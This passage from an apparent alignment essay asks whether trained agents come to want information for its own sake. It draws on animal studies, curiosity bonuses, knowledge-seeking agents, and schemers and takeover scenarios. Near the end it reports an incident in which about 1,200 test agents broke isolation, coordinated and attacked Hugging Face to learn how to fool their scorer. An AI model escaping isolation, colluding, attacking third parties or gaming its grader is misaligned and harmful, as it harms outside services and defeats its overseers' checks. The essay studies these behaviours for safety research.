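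All these cases involve a wrong reward function, not inner misalignment. Premise 1 is that an agent can acquire a desire for a means even when the reward is right. With the right reward in the three-state example, an agent that stayed in the intermediate state would lose 1 per step, and training would tend to correct it. The example shows how much damage a slight desire for a means can do, but not that training would create one. Training has less to correct when pursuing the means does not lower reward, which is often true of gathering information.

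### Motivations learned from text

Developers train a language model to predict text before training it with rewards, so one objection is that the model's motivations may come mainly from the text. Anthropic develops an idea like this in its *persona selection model*, suggesting that we view a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. To predict what an AI wants, we would then ask what sort of character it is playing rather than which means earned it the most reward.

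Anthropic isn't sure how complete this account is. Later training might also give the AI goals that don't belong to any character, and characters may matter less as that training gets longer and more intensive. The scale of this training increased substantially in 2025, and Anthropic expects the trend to continue. The objection is therefore weaker for agents that have practised millions of tasks than for models that have had little training with rewards.

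Learning from text could also make a desire for information more likely. Books and websites describe many curious people, so a model may be able to imitate curiosity before it receives any reward. Training with rewards could then strengthen that curiosity, even if the agent would otherwise never have acted on a general interest in files. But the text also describes librarians who respect their readers' privacy and researchers who stop when they have their answer. Training could strengthen these characters' motives instead, since acting on them would bring just as much reward on ordinary questions.

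### Which motivations training would favour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 as a way to compare such candidates. Under this model, a "cognitive pattern" (a computation inside an AI that influences what it does) does well if the way it acts during training leads training to keep it. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that could do best by this standard. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely connected to it, such as influence over what the AI does after training. Schemers seek this influence because it will help them achieve a long-term goal. Kludges are collections of separate desires for things that tend to earn reward in training.

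In this scheme, a desire for information for its own sake would be part of a kludge. The desire couldn't earn the highest reward by itself, because an agent that only wanted to read would have no reason to write an answer. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible if it means that training adds this desire to other desires. The table applies the model to the research agent and includes the motivation its trainers intended.

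| What the agent wants | What favours this in training | What counts against it | What the agent does with a spare folder once it has its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | The grader means to reward exactly this | It earns less wherever the grader makes mistakes | Leaves it closed |
| Right answers and information (a kludge) | Both desires regularly lead to reward | It has several parts, which may conflict on new tasks | Reads it |
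| Reward (a fitness-seeker) | One goal covers every task | Developers may notice it and train against it | Reads it only if this might raise its reward |
| Long-term power (a schemer) | One goal covers every task | It needs extra reasoning that training may never use | Reads it if this might be useful later and seems safe |

All four agents can earn the same reward on ordinary questions if the grader makes no mistakes. Other factors, such as how simple each motivation is, then determine which agent training produces. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour patterns that apply widely, because it strengthens them in more situations. This would favour goals that cover every task, but also some parts of a kludge over others. For example, an interest in information is useful on most questions, whereas a habit of giving the latest year in the folder helps on very few.

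A further objection to premise 1 is that a capable agent needs only an instrumental desire for information. If it can work out when a file will help, wanting files for their own sake adds nothing to its reward, and lowers it whenever reading is penalised. Working out when a file will help also gets easier as agents become more capable, so a standing desire for information should save them less effort.

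One reply comes from Redwood Research's argument about schemers. A schemer seeks reward because it serves a long-term goal, and must be ready to stop if it no longer does. If reward always serves that goal in training, the reasoning that connects the two may be lost through lack of use, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. In the same way, if reading always helps the research agent answer, the agent may lose the reasoning that connects reading to the answer, and come to want reading for its own sake.

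But the research agent regularly uses much of this reasoning. It has to judge which files will help when it decides what to open first, so it will keep that skill. During training, it may not use the step from "this file won't help" to "so I should leave it closed", because that step affects its reward only if reading has some downside. The objection is therefore strong for agents trained under deadlines and fees, but weak for agents that could always read as much as they liked.

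If training produces a kludge, it may be less dangerous than an agent with a single overriding goal. Redwood Research suspects that AIs with narrow, unintended habits are less ambitious and act coherently only in familiar circumstances. A desire for information could be an exception, since knowing more is useful in unfamiliar circumstances too.

An AI's motivations may also change after training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main causes of what AIs want. An agent that noticed it was reading files for no purpose might decide to stop, or it might decide, as many people have, that knowledge is worth having for its own sake.

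## Telling a desire for information from its use

If reading has no downside, an agent that opens an extra folder after settling its answer may want information for its own sake, or may only be following a habit. A better test is whether the agent will give up something else it wants for an observation that it knows can't change any decision it faces. If it will, it has a final desire for information.

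### Designing the test

Suppose the trainer locks the research agent's answer as soon as the agent submits it. The agent can still open the remaining folder, but doing so uses ten steps it could have spent on the next question. The contents can no longer affect the answer, so the value of the information is zero. An agent that wants information only for its use therefore has no reason to open the folder.

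The agent has to give up something it wants in exchange for the information. Reward may not be suitable, because an agent that gives up reward for a file may just not care about reward. Steps are a better choice if the agent normally uses all the steps it gets.

The folder also has to be useless later. If it contains a history of treaties, it might help with a question about treaties next week, so the trainer should erase the agent's memory between questions and make sure the agent knows this. Otherwise, the agent may give up reward to read the folder because it wrongly expects to use what it reads.

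Finally, the trainer should offer a folder that the agent knows is blank, and opening it should lower the reward by the same amount as opening the full one. An agent that opens both may have a habit of opening folders or may not understand that doing so lowers its reward. If it opens only the full one, it wants something that the contents provide.

An agent that refuses to give up reward for information may still have a weak desire for it, which a test with a smaller loss of reward could reveal. The agent may also recognise the test and hide what it wants.

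### Monkeys and pigeons

Psychologists began running similar tests on animals almost 75 years ago. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results. In the usual design, an animal chooses between two options, and each leads to a short wait followed by either a reward or nothing. With one option, a signal at the start of the wait shows whether the reward will come. The animal can't use the signal to get more reward.

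Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave macaque monkeys water rewards of varying size and found that the monkeys sought advance information about the size. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes how their experiments measured this preference. The monkeys could choose between three targets:

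- After the "100% info" target, a cue always showed whether the reward would be large or small.
- After the "50% info" target, the monkey sometimes saw one of these cues and sometimes saw a cue that gave nothing away.
- After the "0% info" target, the cue never gave anything away.

The monkeys strongly preferred the 100% target to the 50% target, and preferred the 50% target to the 0% target. Ajuwon and colleagues add that midbrain dopamine neurons respond to the value of information as well as to the value of food and water. But the targets brought the same amount of water, so these preferences don't show that the monkeys would accept less water to get the information.

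Pigeons often choose early information about food over a better chance of getting it. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the standard experiment, in which a hungry bird chooses between two options. The informative option brings food 20 per cent of the time, and a signal shows straight away whether food will come in 10 seconds. The other option brings food 50 per cent of the time, but its signals don't show whether food will come. In 100 choices, a bird that always picks the informative option gets food about 20 times instead of 50.

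Other versions change how much food the animal gives up by choosing the informative option. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes an experiment in which one option gave a pigeon a 20 per cent chance of 10 pellets, with a green light signalling the pellets and a red light signalling nothing. The other option always gave 3 pellets, one more than the first gave on average. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* reports that animals in some conditions prefer an option that brings as little as 10 per cent of the food the alternative provides.

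The birds in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* also faced risky choices without informative signals, which serves a similar purpose to offering a blank folder. Without the signals, their choices generally followed the amount of food on offer, and they collected an average of 91.5 food rewards over the last five sessions, compared with 51.2 with the signals. So the birds did care about food, and the signals led them to give it up.

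Not all animals behave like this. Rats prefer the informative option when it means giving up little or no food but, unlike pigeons and starlings, stop choosing it when they would have to give up a lot. Goldfish showed no preference for it, even after learning how the task worked. Even pigeons don't always put information first. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food or faster information*, hungry birds preferred getting food sooner to getting information sooner, but were indifferent between sooner information and a higher chance of food.

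### What else the animals might want

A pigeon that gives up food for a signal may want something other than information. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* discusses a common explanation, which is that the birds ignore the signal for no food. Suppose the informative option shows either a red light, which means food, or a blue light, which means none. The other option shows a green or yellow light, and food follows half the time with either colour. A bird that ignores the blue light compares only red with green and yellow, and chooses the informative option for its red light, which always brings food.

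An animal might also enjoy looking forward to a reward. A monkey would then choose a cue that announces a large drink because the cue makes the wait more pleasant. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* found brain signals in people that fit both this explanation and the idea that people value information for its own sake, so such recordings don't show which is right.

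A third explanation is that the birds follow a rule that works in the wild. A wild bird that learns there is no food can leave at once, whereas the bird in the experiment has to wait for the next trial. Suppose the pigeon in the standard experiment could leave as soon as it saw the bad signal. If it chose the informative option 100 times, it would wait 10 seconds on 20 of them and get food each time, which is one portion for every 10 seconds of waiting. If it chose the other option 100 times, it would wait 10 seconds every time and get 50 portions, or one for every 20 seconds. If finding the next opportunity took no time, the informative option would bring in food twice as fast. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a model of this kind for starlings. On this view, the desire for information is instrumental, but the experiment has removed the information's benefit.

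The animals might also use the signals to prepare. A pigeon that knows whether food is coming can move towards the feeder early or rest accordingly. Ajuwon and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain why an animal gives up a lot of food for the signals.

A good test of whether an animal wants information or just good news is to offer signals that only announce bad outcomes. Pigeons don't seem to want these. Rats prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal announces food, which suggests that they value more than the good news. Macaques want more information when they are more uncertain, and they seek information about what they would have received from a different choice. Looking forward to a reward can't explain this last behaviour, because the monkey has already missed the reward, but it might be trying to learn something useful for later choices.

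Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that macaques provide the most convincing evidence of curiosity like ours, and that the question remains open for most other species. The pigeon experiments show the largest sacrifices but are weaker evidence of a desire for information, since a liking for red lights would explain many of the results. Similarly, if the research agent gives up reward to open a folder after submitting its answer, it may only want to see the answer confirmed. The trainer could check by offering one folder that could only confirm the answer and another that could only show that it was wrong. An agent that wanted information would give up reward to open both.

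### Agents with a reward for curiosity

Trainers sometimes reward curiosity on purpose. In a large maze where only the exit brings reward, an untrained agent wandering at random may never find the exit, so training has nothing to reinforce. One solution is to add a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for seeing things it failed to predict. The reward at step t becomes

rₜ + βeₜ,

where rₜ is the ordinary reward, eₜ is the error in the agent's prediction of what it would see next, and β sets the size of the bonus. A new room is hard to predict, so the agent goes in. As it learns what the room looks like, the error shrinks and the agent moves on.

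This fails if the maze contains a television showing random static. The agent can never learn to predict the static, so the bonus never shrinks, and the agent may stay in front of the screen instead of looking for the exit. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

We can measure surprise in bits, where a fair coin toss gives one bit on average. In the earlier example, answer A was right 60 per cent of the time, and a file pointed to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The file therefore points to A in 56 per cent of cases, so reading it gives 0.99 bits of surprise on average. A television that shows the result of a new coin toss at every step gives one bit each time. An agent rewarded for surprise would choose the television over the file, and would keep watching after it had nothing left to learn from the file.

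This agent desires surprise, which usually accompanies information in the maze but can also occur without it. Watching static, for example, teaches the agent nothing about the maze. The agent still appears to pass the test for a final desire for information, because it gives up the exit for observations it can't use. A trainer who tries to instil curiosity can therefore end up with an unintended motivation, just as a trainer who rewards right answers can.

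### Predicting the world or understanding it

The television captures the agent's attention but does little harm. An agent with more influence over its surroundings could change them to get more of what it wants, and the changes it would make depend on exactly what it wants. Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo discussed this in 2020 in comments on a draft of Ngo's report. Ngo published the comments in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*.

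The exchange began when Adam Gleave asked whether an AI would need to run small experiments on the world to predict it well. Ngo replied that an AI that did so would still be much closer to a system that only makes predictions than to one that tries to impose its will. Kokotajlo thought this impression came from our image of human scientists, who stay in their labs and take no interest in politics.

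He asked Ngo to imagine natural selection acting on AIs that can move around and that survive by predicting well. He expected that the winners would at first walk into a pitch-black hole, where nothing happens and every prediction is right. With enough selection, they would instead gather resources, improve their abilities, take over the world, and make it simple, predictable and secure, so that they could keep predicting it forever. If each AI lived too briefly to do this, but long enough that hiding in a hole was not the best strategy, he expected an intermediate kind of AI that was hungry for data but still cared a lot about acquiring resources.

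Ngo objected that Kokotajlo had to show more than that taking over the world would improve an agent's predictions. Because takeover is impossible during training, Kokotajlo also had to show that training would give the agent motives and skills that would later lead it to take over. Ngo described an agent that has plentiful data and read-only access to the internet, and that learns to use its abilities only to find and scroll through pages. If it is trained to answer questions about the internet, it may come to want either to predict the world or to understand it. He thought that, of the two, only the desire to predict gives an agent a reason to seek control.

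Kokotajlo accepted that an AI could interact with the world without being much of an agent. But he thought goals would become more likely as trainers moved from a fixed collection of text to read-only web access, then to editing the web, and finally to robot limbs and cameras. He also doubted that plentiful data would make planning useless, because a plan might help the agent find an answer with less computation or avoid disturbing observers who would react. He asked, too, what "understanding" was supposed to mean.

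Ngo is right that the details of training matter, since training can't reinforce a plan to simplify the world if the research agent never has a chance to carry one out. But his claim about understanding seems too strong. Someone who wants to understand the world has no reason to make it duller, but may have reasons to control parts of it. Physicists need money, land and electricity to run a particle accelerator, and an experimenter has to hold some variables constant to see how others change. A desire to understand would therefore still give an agent some reasons to seek control, though fewer than a desire to predict would.

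### Knowledge-seeking agents

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau and his colleagues gave one precise meaning to wanting to understand. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe their knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses the actions that it expects to change its beliefs the most. The agent starts with a set of possible models of its environment and a probability for each. Let w(ν | h) be the probability it gives to model ν after a history h, and let h′ be its history after it has explored. The information it has gained is

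Σᵥ w(ν | h′) log₂ [w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h)],

where the sum runs over all the models. This is zero if the agent's beliefs stay the same, and grows as they move further from where they started. The agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, since otherwise it would have changed them already, but it can predict that some actions will move them further than others.

A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't get stuck in front of the television. Once it knows that the coin is fair, another toss won't change its beliefs, so it expects to gain no information. It expects to gain 0.27 bits about the right answer from the 80 per cent file. The remaining 0.72 bits of surprise come from the file's unreliability. The agent also wouldn't go into Kokotajlo's hole, because it would learn nothing there. However, this only works if the agent has a good idea of what it doesn't know. If it suspects that a hidden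 pattern generates the static, it will keep watching until it has ruled this out.

Other agents use the same idea to explore, but ultimately seek reward. One is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". The more Inq expects to learn from a period of exploration, the more likely it is to explore. As it runs out of things to learn, it explores less and gets more reward.

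Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, given suitable assumptions about how it discounts future reward. This means that in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best attainable from its current position. An agent trapped in an inescapable pit therefore counts as optimal, since no agent could do better from there.

### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

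Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent is bound to run into trouble in a dangerous world. They assume that there is "no heaven", meaning that no course of action brings close to the maximum reward forever. They call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it, each with at least some fixed chance of success. Their theorem states that, with probability 1, any event the agent might cause either happens or stops being accessible.

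One possible event is the agent's destruction. Eventually, the agent will either be destroyed or lose any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that it would have to lose much of its power to lose them all. They point out that even a pen gives a person this ability, as staff at mental hospitals know.

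The reason is that the agent can never finish testing. Suppose it has a lever that has never done anything good. In some computable environment that fits everything the agent has seen, the next pull brings large rewards from then on. To be sure of doing well in every computable environment, the agent has to keep testing such possibilities. If each pull has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 100 pulls is 37 per cent, and of surviving 500, less than 1 per cent. An agent already getting close to the maximum reward could stop testing and still do well, so the proof rules out this case by assuming there is no "heaven".

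The same argument applies to events that harm others. If the research agent were this thorough and kept getting chances to delete an archive, it would eventually delete it or lose the ability to do so.

No trainer needs a guarantee that covers every computable environment, including absurd ones, though, and a practical agent can leave the lever alone. The theorem is also about agents that explore in order to earn reward, so it doesn't prove that every agent with a final desire for information will destroy itself. It shows that an agent can't learn by trying everything and also stay safe when some mistakes are permanent. A desire for information gives an agent a reason to try things, but the only reason it gives to care whether a mistake is permanent is that destroying itself would end its learning.

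Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows the dangers. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. Mentee can be as inquisitive as Inq, but its safety depends on the mentor's judgement about what to try.

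### Would a curious AI be safe?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would itself make an AI safe. When he launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people in it is much more interesting than one without them.

This argument has some merit. A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to preserve things it has not yet studied, and people are complicated and hard to replace. It would also have no reason to want the simple, predictable world that Kokotajlo described. An agent that can't foresee which questions it will want to answer should be reluctant to destroy a source of evidence.

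Finding someone interesting doesn't guarantee treating them well. The researchers who studied pigeons kept the birds hungry, despite finding them interesting, because hungry birds gave better data. An AI that wanted to understand people might likewise learn more by putting them in unusual situations than by letting them live as they wished.

Musk's comparison also leaves out most of the alternatives. People may be more interesting than an empty planet, but a curious AI could use the same land and energy for other things, such as building a telescope or creating millions of artificial minds to study. If it had to choose, it would keep people only if it learned more from them than from those other projects.

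An agent also gains less information from a subject as it learns more about it. Cohen and colleagues note that the agents they describe can gain only a finite amount of information in total if their initial uncertainty is finite. So an AI that protected people only because it wanted to learn from them would have less reason to protect them over time, and might keep detailed records instead.

Musk's argument also assumes that trainers can instil exactly the right kind of curiosity. The noisy TV problem shows how easily an agent can come to want surprise instead, and a reward for accurate predictions could teach it to prefer an orderly world. Curious people are often good company, but they usually also care about others and accept limits on how they find things out. Without such limits, a final desire for information would be a poor basis for safety.

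### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is, outside an experiment, to identify a desire for information. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Around 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

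METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another. It concludes that the attack seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

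| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand or obtain the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. METR warns that it didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, and that the AI systems doing the analysis made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation.

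Most of this fits an instrumental desire. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and many of the agents were working on one of these. They had already found a way to produce the right final answer, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting it improperly. (OpenAI had not set up this check.) They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

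Some agents also weighed the usefulness of information against the risk of getting it. One planned a risky experiment on the scorer but gave it up shortly before submitting its work. It reasoned that it already had strong evidence, that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, and that it might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent. An agent that strongly wanted information for its own sake might have gone ahead. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. METR attributes this partly to a lack of results that would help to fool the scorer, though many of the agents' runs had ended by then.

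Other behaviour fits an instrumental desire less well. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and acted on a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. One agent, in METR's paraphrase, gave "the intellectual value" as a reason for work that didn't help with its own task. But a vague hope can still be instrumental. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time left loses little by looking around, so even a small chance of a useful discovery may justify the search.

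Some agents arranged to send evidence about the scorer to the others after their own runs had ended, and some of them risked failing their own tasks by doing so. This is better evidence of a desire to help other agents than of curiosity. The senders would never see the results, and a desire to know something isn't satisfied when only others find it out. They described what they were doing as altruistic, and the evidence was useful to the group. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain their behaviour.

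On balance, the evidence favours an instrumental desire for information about the scorer, though some agents may also have had a final one. The attack was equally harmful either way, but the two desires call for different remedies. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer only to pass impossible tasks, removing those tasks should remove most of their interest in it. If they wanted to understand it for its own sake, the same behaviour could return on tasks they could solve.

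Experiments that change one part of the situation at a time could separate the two.

| What the experimenter changes | An agent that wants only the use of the information | An agent that also wants the information for itself |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can solve its task as intended | Solves the task and ignores the scorer | Solves the task and may still investigate the scorer |
| The agent's score is final, and the agent knows it | Stops investigating | Continues if the price is low enough |
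| The agent receives a full description of the scorer that it trusts | Uses the description and looks no further | Turns to other things it doesn't know |
| The agent can pay to learn about a scorer that no agent will ever face | Refuses | Pays |

The last of these is closest to the test with the locked answer. It also rules out a desire to help other agents, since none of them could use the information. The experimenter would still need to offer a message containing no information for the same loss of reward, in case the agent had learned to accept whatever it was offered. The agent's written reasoning could help, but its choices when information lowers its reward are better evidence.

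METR investigated what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour arose in training. It also could not run new experiments on the internal OpenAI model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident. The other 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so outside researchers could still run such experiments on it.

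## What a penalty must do to change a motivation

If experiments showed that an agent wanted information for its own sake, its trainers would still have to remove the desire. According to premises 2 and 3, a penalty can do this only in situations where acting on the desire lowers reward, and such situations are rare. How rare they can be while the penalty still works depends on how much reward the agent loses in them, and on which other agent we compare it with.

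### How often a habit has to lose reward

Suppose a habit raises reward by g in most episodes and lowers it by l in the rest, which make up a share q of the total. Its average effect on reward is

(1 − q)g − ql,

which is negative only if q is greater than g/(g + l). As an illustration, let g be 1. If l is also 1, the habit has to lose reward in more than 50 per cent of episodes before the agent would do better without it. If l is 9, the share falls to 10 per cent, and if l is 99, it falls to 1 per cent.

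In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, a helpful folder raised the research agent's chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points, and a misleading one lowered it by 10. Misleading folders would have to outnumber helpful ones by more than five to one for reading to lower the agent's average reward, which is hardly realistic. But if the trainer puts some files off limits, and opening one reduces the agent's reward by 4.5 overall, forbidden files need to appear on only a little over 10 per cent of questions to have the same effect.

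So a trainer can make up for rare situations with heavy penalties, but training then becomes less steady and mistakes do more harm. With l at 99 and q at 1 per cent, a batch of 50 training episodes has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no penalty, so most batches strengthen the habit and the rest weaken it sharply. If the trainer wrongly deducts 99 for one legitimate reading in every 100, this cancels the agent's gains from the other 99, and the agent may stop reading altogether.

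The formula assumes that the agent has the habit in both kinds of episode or in neither. An agent that can tell them apart may keep the habit where it raises reward and drop it elsewhere (conditional suppression), however large the penalty.

### What the gain is measured against

These figures compare an agent that reads with one that doesn't, but trainers want a research agent that reads whatever helps it answer and nothing else.

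Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each right answer. Every question comes with a useful folder, and reading it carries no penalty and raises the chance of a right answer from 30 to 80 per cent. One question in 20 also comes with a spare folder that the agent knows is useless, and opening it lowers the reward by 0.1.

| Agent | Reads useful folders | Reads spare folders | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
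| No interest in files | No | No | 0.300 |
| Wants only to answer | Yes | No | 0.800 |
| Also wants information for itself | Yes | Yes | 0.795 |

The third agent gains 0.495 over the first, so its desire for information looks almost impossible to penalise, but it loses 0.005 compared with the second. The second and third agents both read the useful folders, so the desire for information adds nothing there and g is zero. When g is zero, any share q above zero makes the average effect negative.

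This is a serious objection to premise 3. Ngo thought that robustly useful motivations would be hard to penalise because acting on them raises reward nearly everywhere. But the intended motivation raises reward in the same places and by the same amount. The unintended one differs only in that it also leads to useless information-gathering, which a trainer can penalise without discouraging any real research.

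The objection needs some qualification, because a loss of 0.005 is only 0.6 per cent of the best score. A training process that stops within 1 per cent of that score could leave the desire in place. The agent that wants only to answer also has to judge which folders are useless. If it wrongly left one useful folder in 100 closed, it would also lose 0.005, and neither agent would have an advantage.

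Early in training, the agent may not yet be able to tell useful folders from useless ones, so the alternative to reading everything is reading nothing. The desire can then form while reading adds 0.5 per question, and the trainer has to remove it later, when it lowers reward by only 0.005 per question. A trainer can make removal more likely by using more spare folders or a higher charge. With spare folders on half the questions and a charge of 0.2, the desire would lower reward by 0.1 per question, an eighth of the best score.

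### Moving the coin

The CoinRun experiments support the objection. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that learned to run right and ignore the coin, but it still picked up many of the moved coins because they lay in its path.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and measured how often this happened. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept going after passing it.

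Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved this behaviour, and that moving it in more levels improved it further.

At a share of 2 per cent, an agent that runs right and ignores the coin misses it in less than 1 per cent of all levels, if it bumps into the coin about 55 per cent of the time. Running right therefore does much better than standing still. Training corrected it anyway, presumably because an agent that went for the coin did slightly better. We would expect this if the relevant comparison is with the intended agent.

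The altered levels may not have to cover everything the agent will meet later. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. In a maze experiment, however, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size. The agents' behaviour improved as the region grew, but they still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

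A trainer can easily move a coin, and an agent that ignores the coin then fails immediately. Adding a useless file doesn't cause such a failure, so the trainer has to penalise reading, and the choice of penalty affects what training can correct.

### The prices an agent meets in training

Suppose the research agent values reading any file, even a useless one, at v, measured on the same scale as its reward. If opening a useless file lowers its reward by c, the agent opens the file only when v is greater than c.

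Suppose the agent's desire to open files starts at a strength of v = 0.8, and each useless file it opens carries a penalty of 0.5. The agent opens these files and loses reward, so training weakens the desire. Once v falls just below 0.5, the agent leaves the files closed and earns as much as an agent that wants only to answer, so the reward no longer pushes v down. If it later finds files with a penalty of 0.1, or none, it opens them all. Training has stopped the agent from opening files that carry the original penalty, but most of the desire remains.

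A smaller penalty would expose a weaker desire. If opening a file carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent keeps opening useless files until the desire's value, v, falls below 0.01. But it loses only 0.01 on each, which may be too little to affect training. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because an agent with a weak desire then stops opening them. In this model, a desire worth v can never lose the agent more than v per useless file, however large the penalty.

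But the trainer can offer more files. If each file opened carries a penalty of 0.01, an agent that opens 100 useless files loses a full point, as much as a right answer earns. Training with a range of penalties, and with many useless files when the penalty is low, could weaken the desire a good deal. It could not remove the desire, because when the penalty is zero, an agent that reads everything earns as much as one that reads only what it needs.

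The model assumes that training acts on v, but a network might learn something else, such as a rule to leave files closed whenever it sees a charge. Even perfect grading would not determine which it learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent trained on labels that are always correct might learn to predict the correct labels, or the labels a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only in unfamiliar cases, where the engineer would be fooled. The research agent might likewise learn to leave closed the files that are useless, or the files its grader would call useless.

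### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Choosing prices and useless files by hand would be laborious, but trainers can automate some of the work. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a developer specifies which features of an environment can vary, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings.

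The obvious algorithms don't work well. Walls placed at random rarely form anything like a real maze. An adversary trained to make the agent fail has the opposite problem, since the surest way to cause failure is to put the goal where no agent can reach it.

One solution, called PAIRED, trains three networks together. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train. The adversary earns the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's, so it earns nothing from an impossible maze, where both agents get zero. It does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Among these it tends to build the easiest, because the antagonist earns more by finishing quickly. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

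The researchers tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed. On one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, agents trained against the purely hostile adversary in 10 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes in none. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none.

The difference between the two agents' rewards is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible reward on that level:

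Regret(π, θ) = maxₚ V(p, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here θ is the level, V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π on it, and the maximum is over all policies p. Dennis and colleagues used regret to make agents more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues realised that it could also correct agents' goals, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on levels where that goal leads it away from the right one.

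They prove that this works if training keeps the agent's regret low against an ideal adversary. If the agent can see which level it is on, some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of this, the agent falls at most ε short of the best possible reward on any level, or on any mixture of levels it meets later. Ordinary training, which maximises average reward, gives no such guarantee.

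Their experiments put a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In each, they varied the share of training levels on which a tempting wrong goal conflicted with the right one. The table shows roughly how large this share had to be before ordinary training on randomly drawn levels taught the mouse the right goal.

| Right goal | Tempting wrong goal | Share of levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
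| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys, including surplus ones | 10% |

Two of these shares are well above the 2 per cent that greatly improved behaviour in CoinRun, so the share of distinguishing environments needed varies between games. Of the three temptations, only keys are a useful means to the right goal. Correcting the pursuit of keys took about the same share as correcting the pursuit of the corner, so these results don't suggest that useful means are especially hard to correct, though three small games aren't enough to settle this.

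The adversarial methods usually did better. In the corner maze, they all taught the right goal when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. The most powerful version could edit levels as well as replay them, and had access to the exact best score for each. It was highly robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. Some versions also worked when none of the original levels distinguished the goals, provided that the adversary's edits could create levels that did.

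An adversary without the exact best score for a level had to estimate it from the highest score the mouse had ever achieved there. This failed badly with the keys and chests. The mouse was unlikely to get a high score by luck on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated both the best score and the mouse's regret. With these estimates, the adversary that could edit levels did worse than random selection. A trainer of research agents would face a similar problem, because measuring the regret from needless reading requires knowing how well the agent could have done with less reading.

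An adversary also can't help if reading files doesn't lower reward on any level. An agent that opens every file and writes the best answer then has zero regret on every level, so the adversary can't find one with positive regret. It can help only if the trainer lets it change something that makes reading lower reward, such as the penalty per file.

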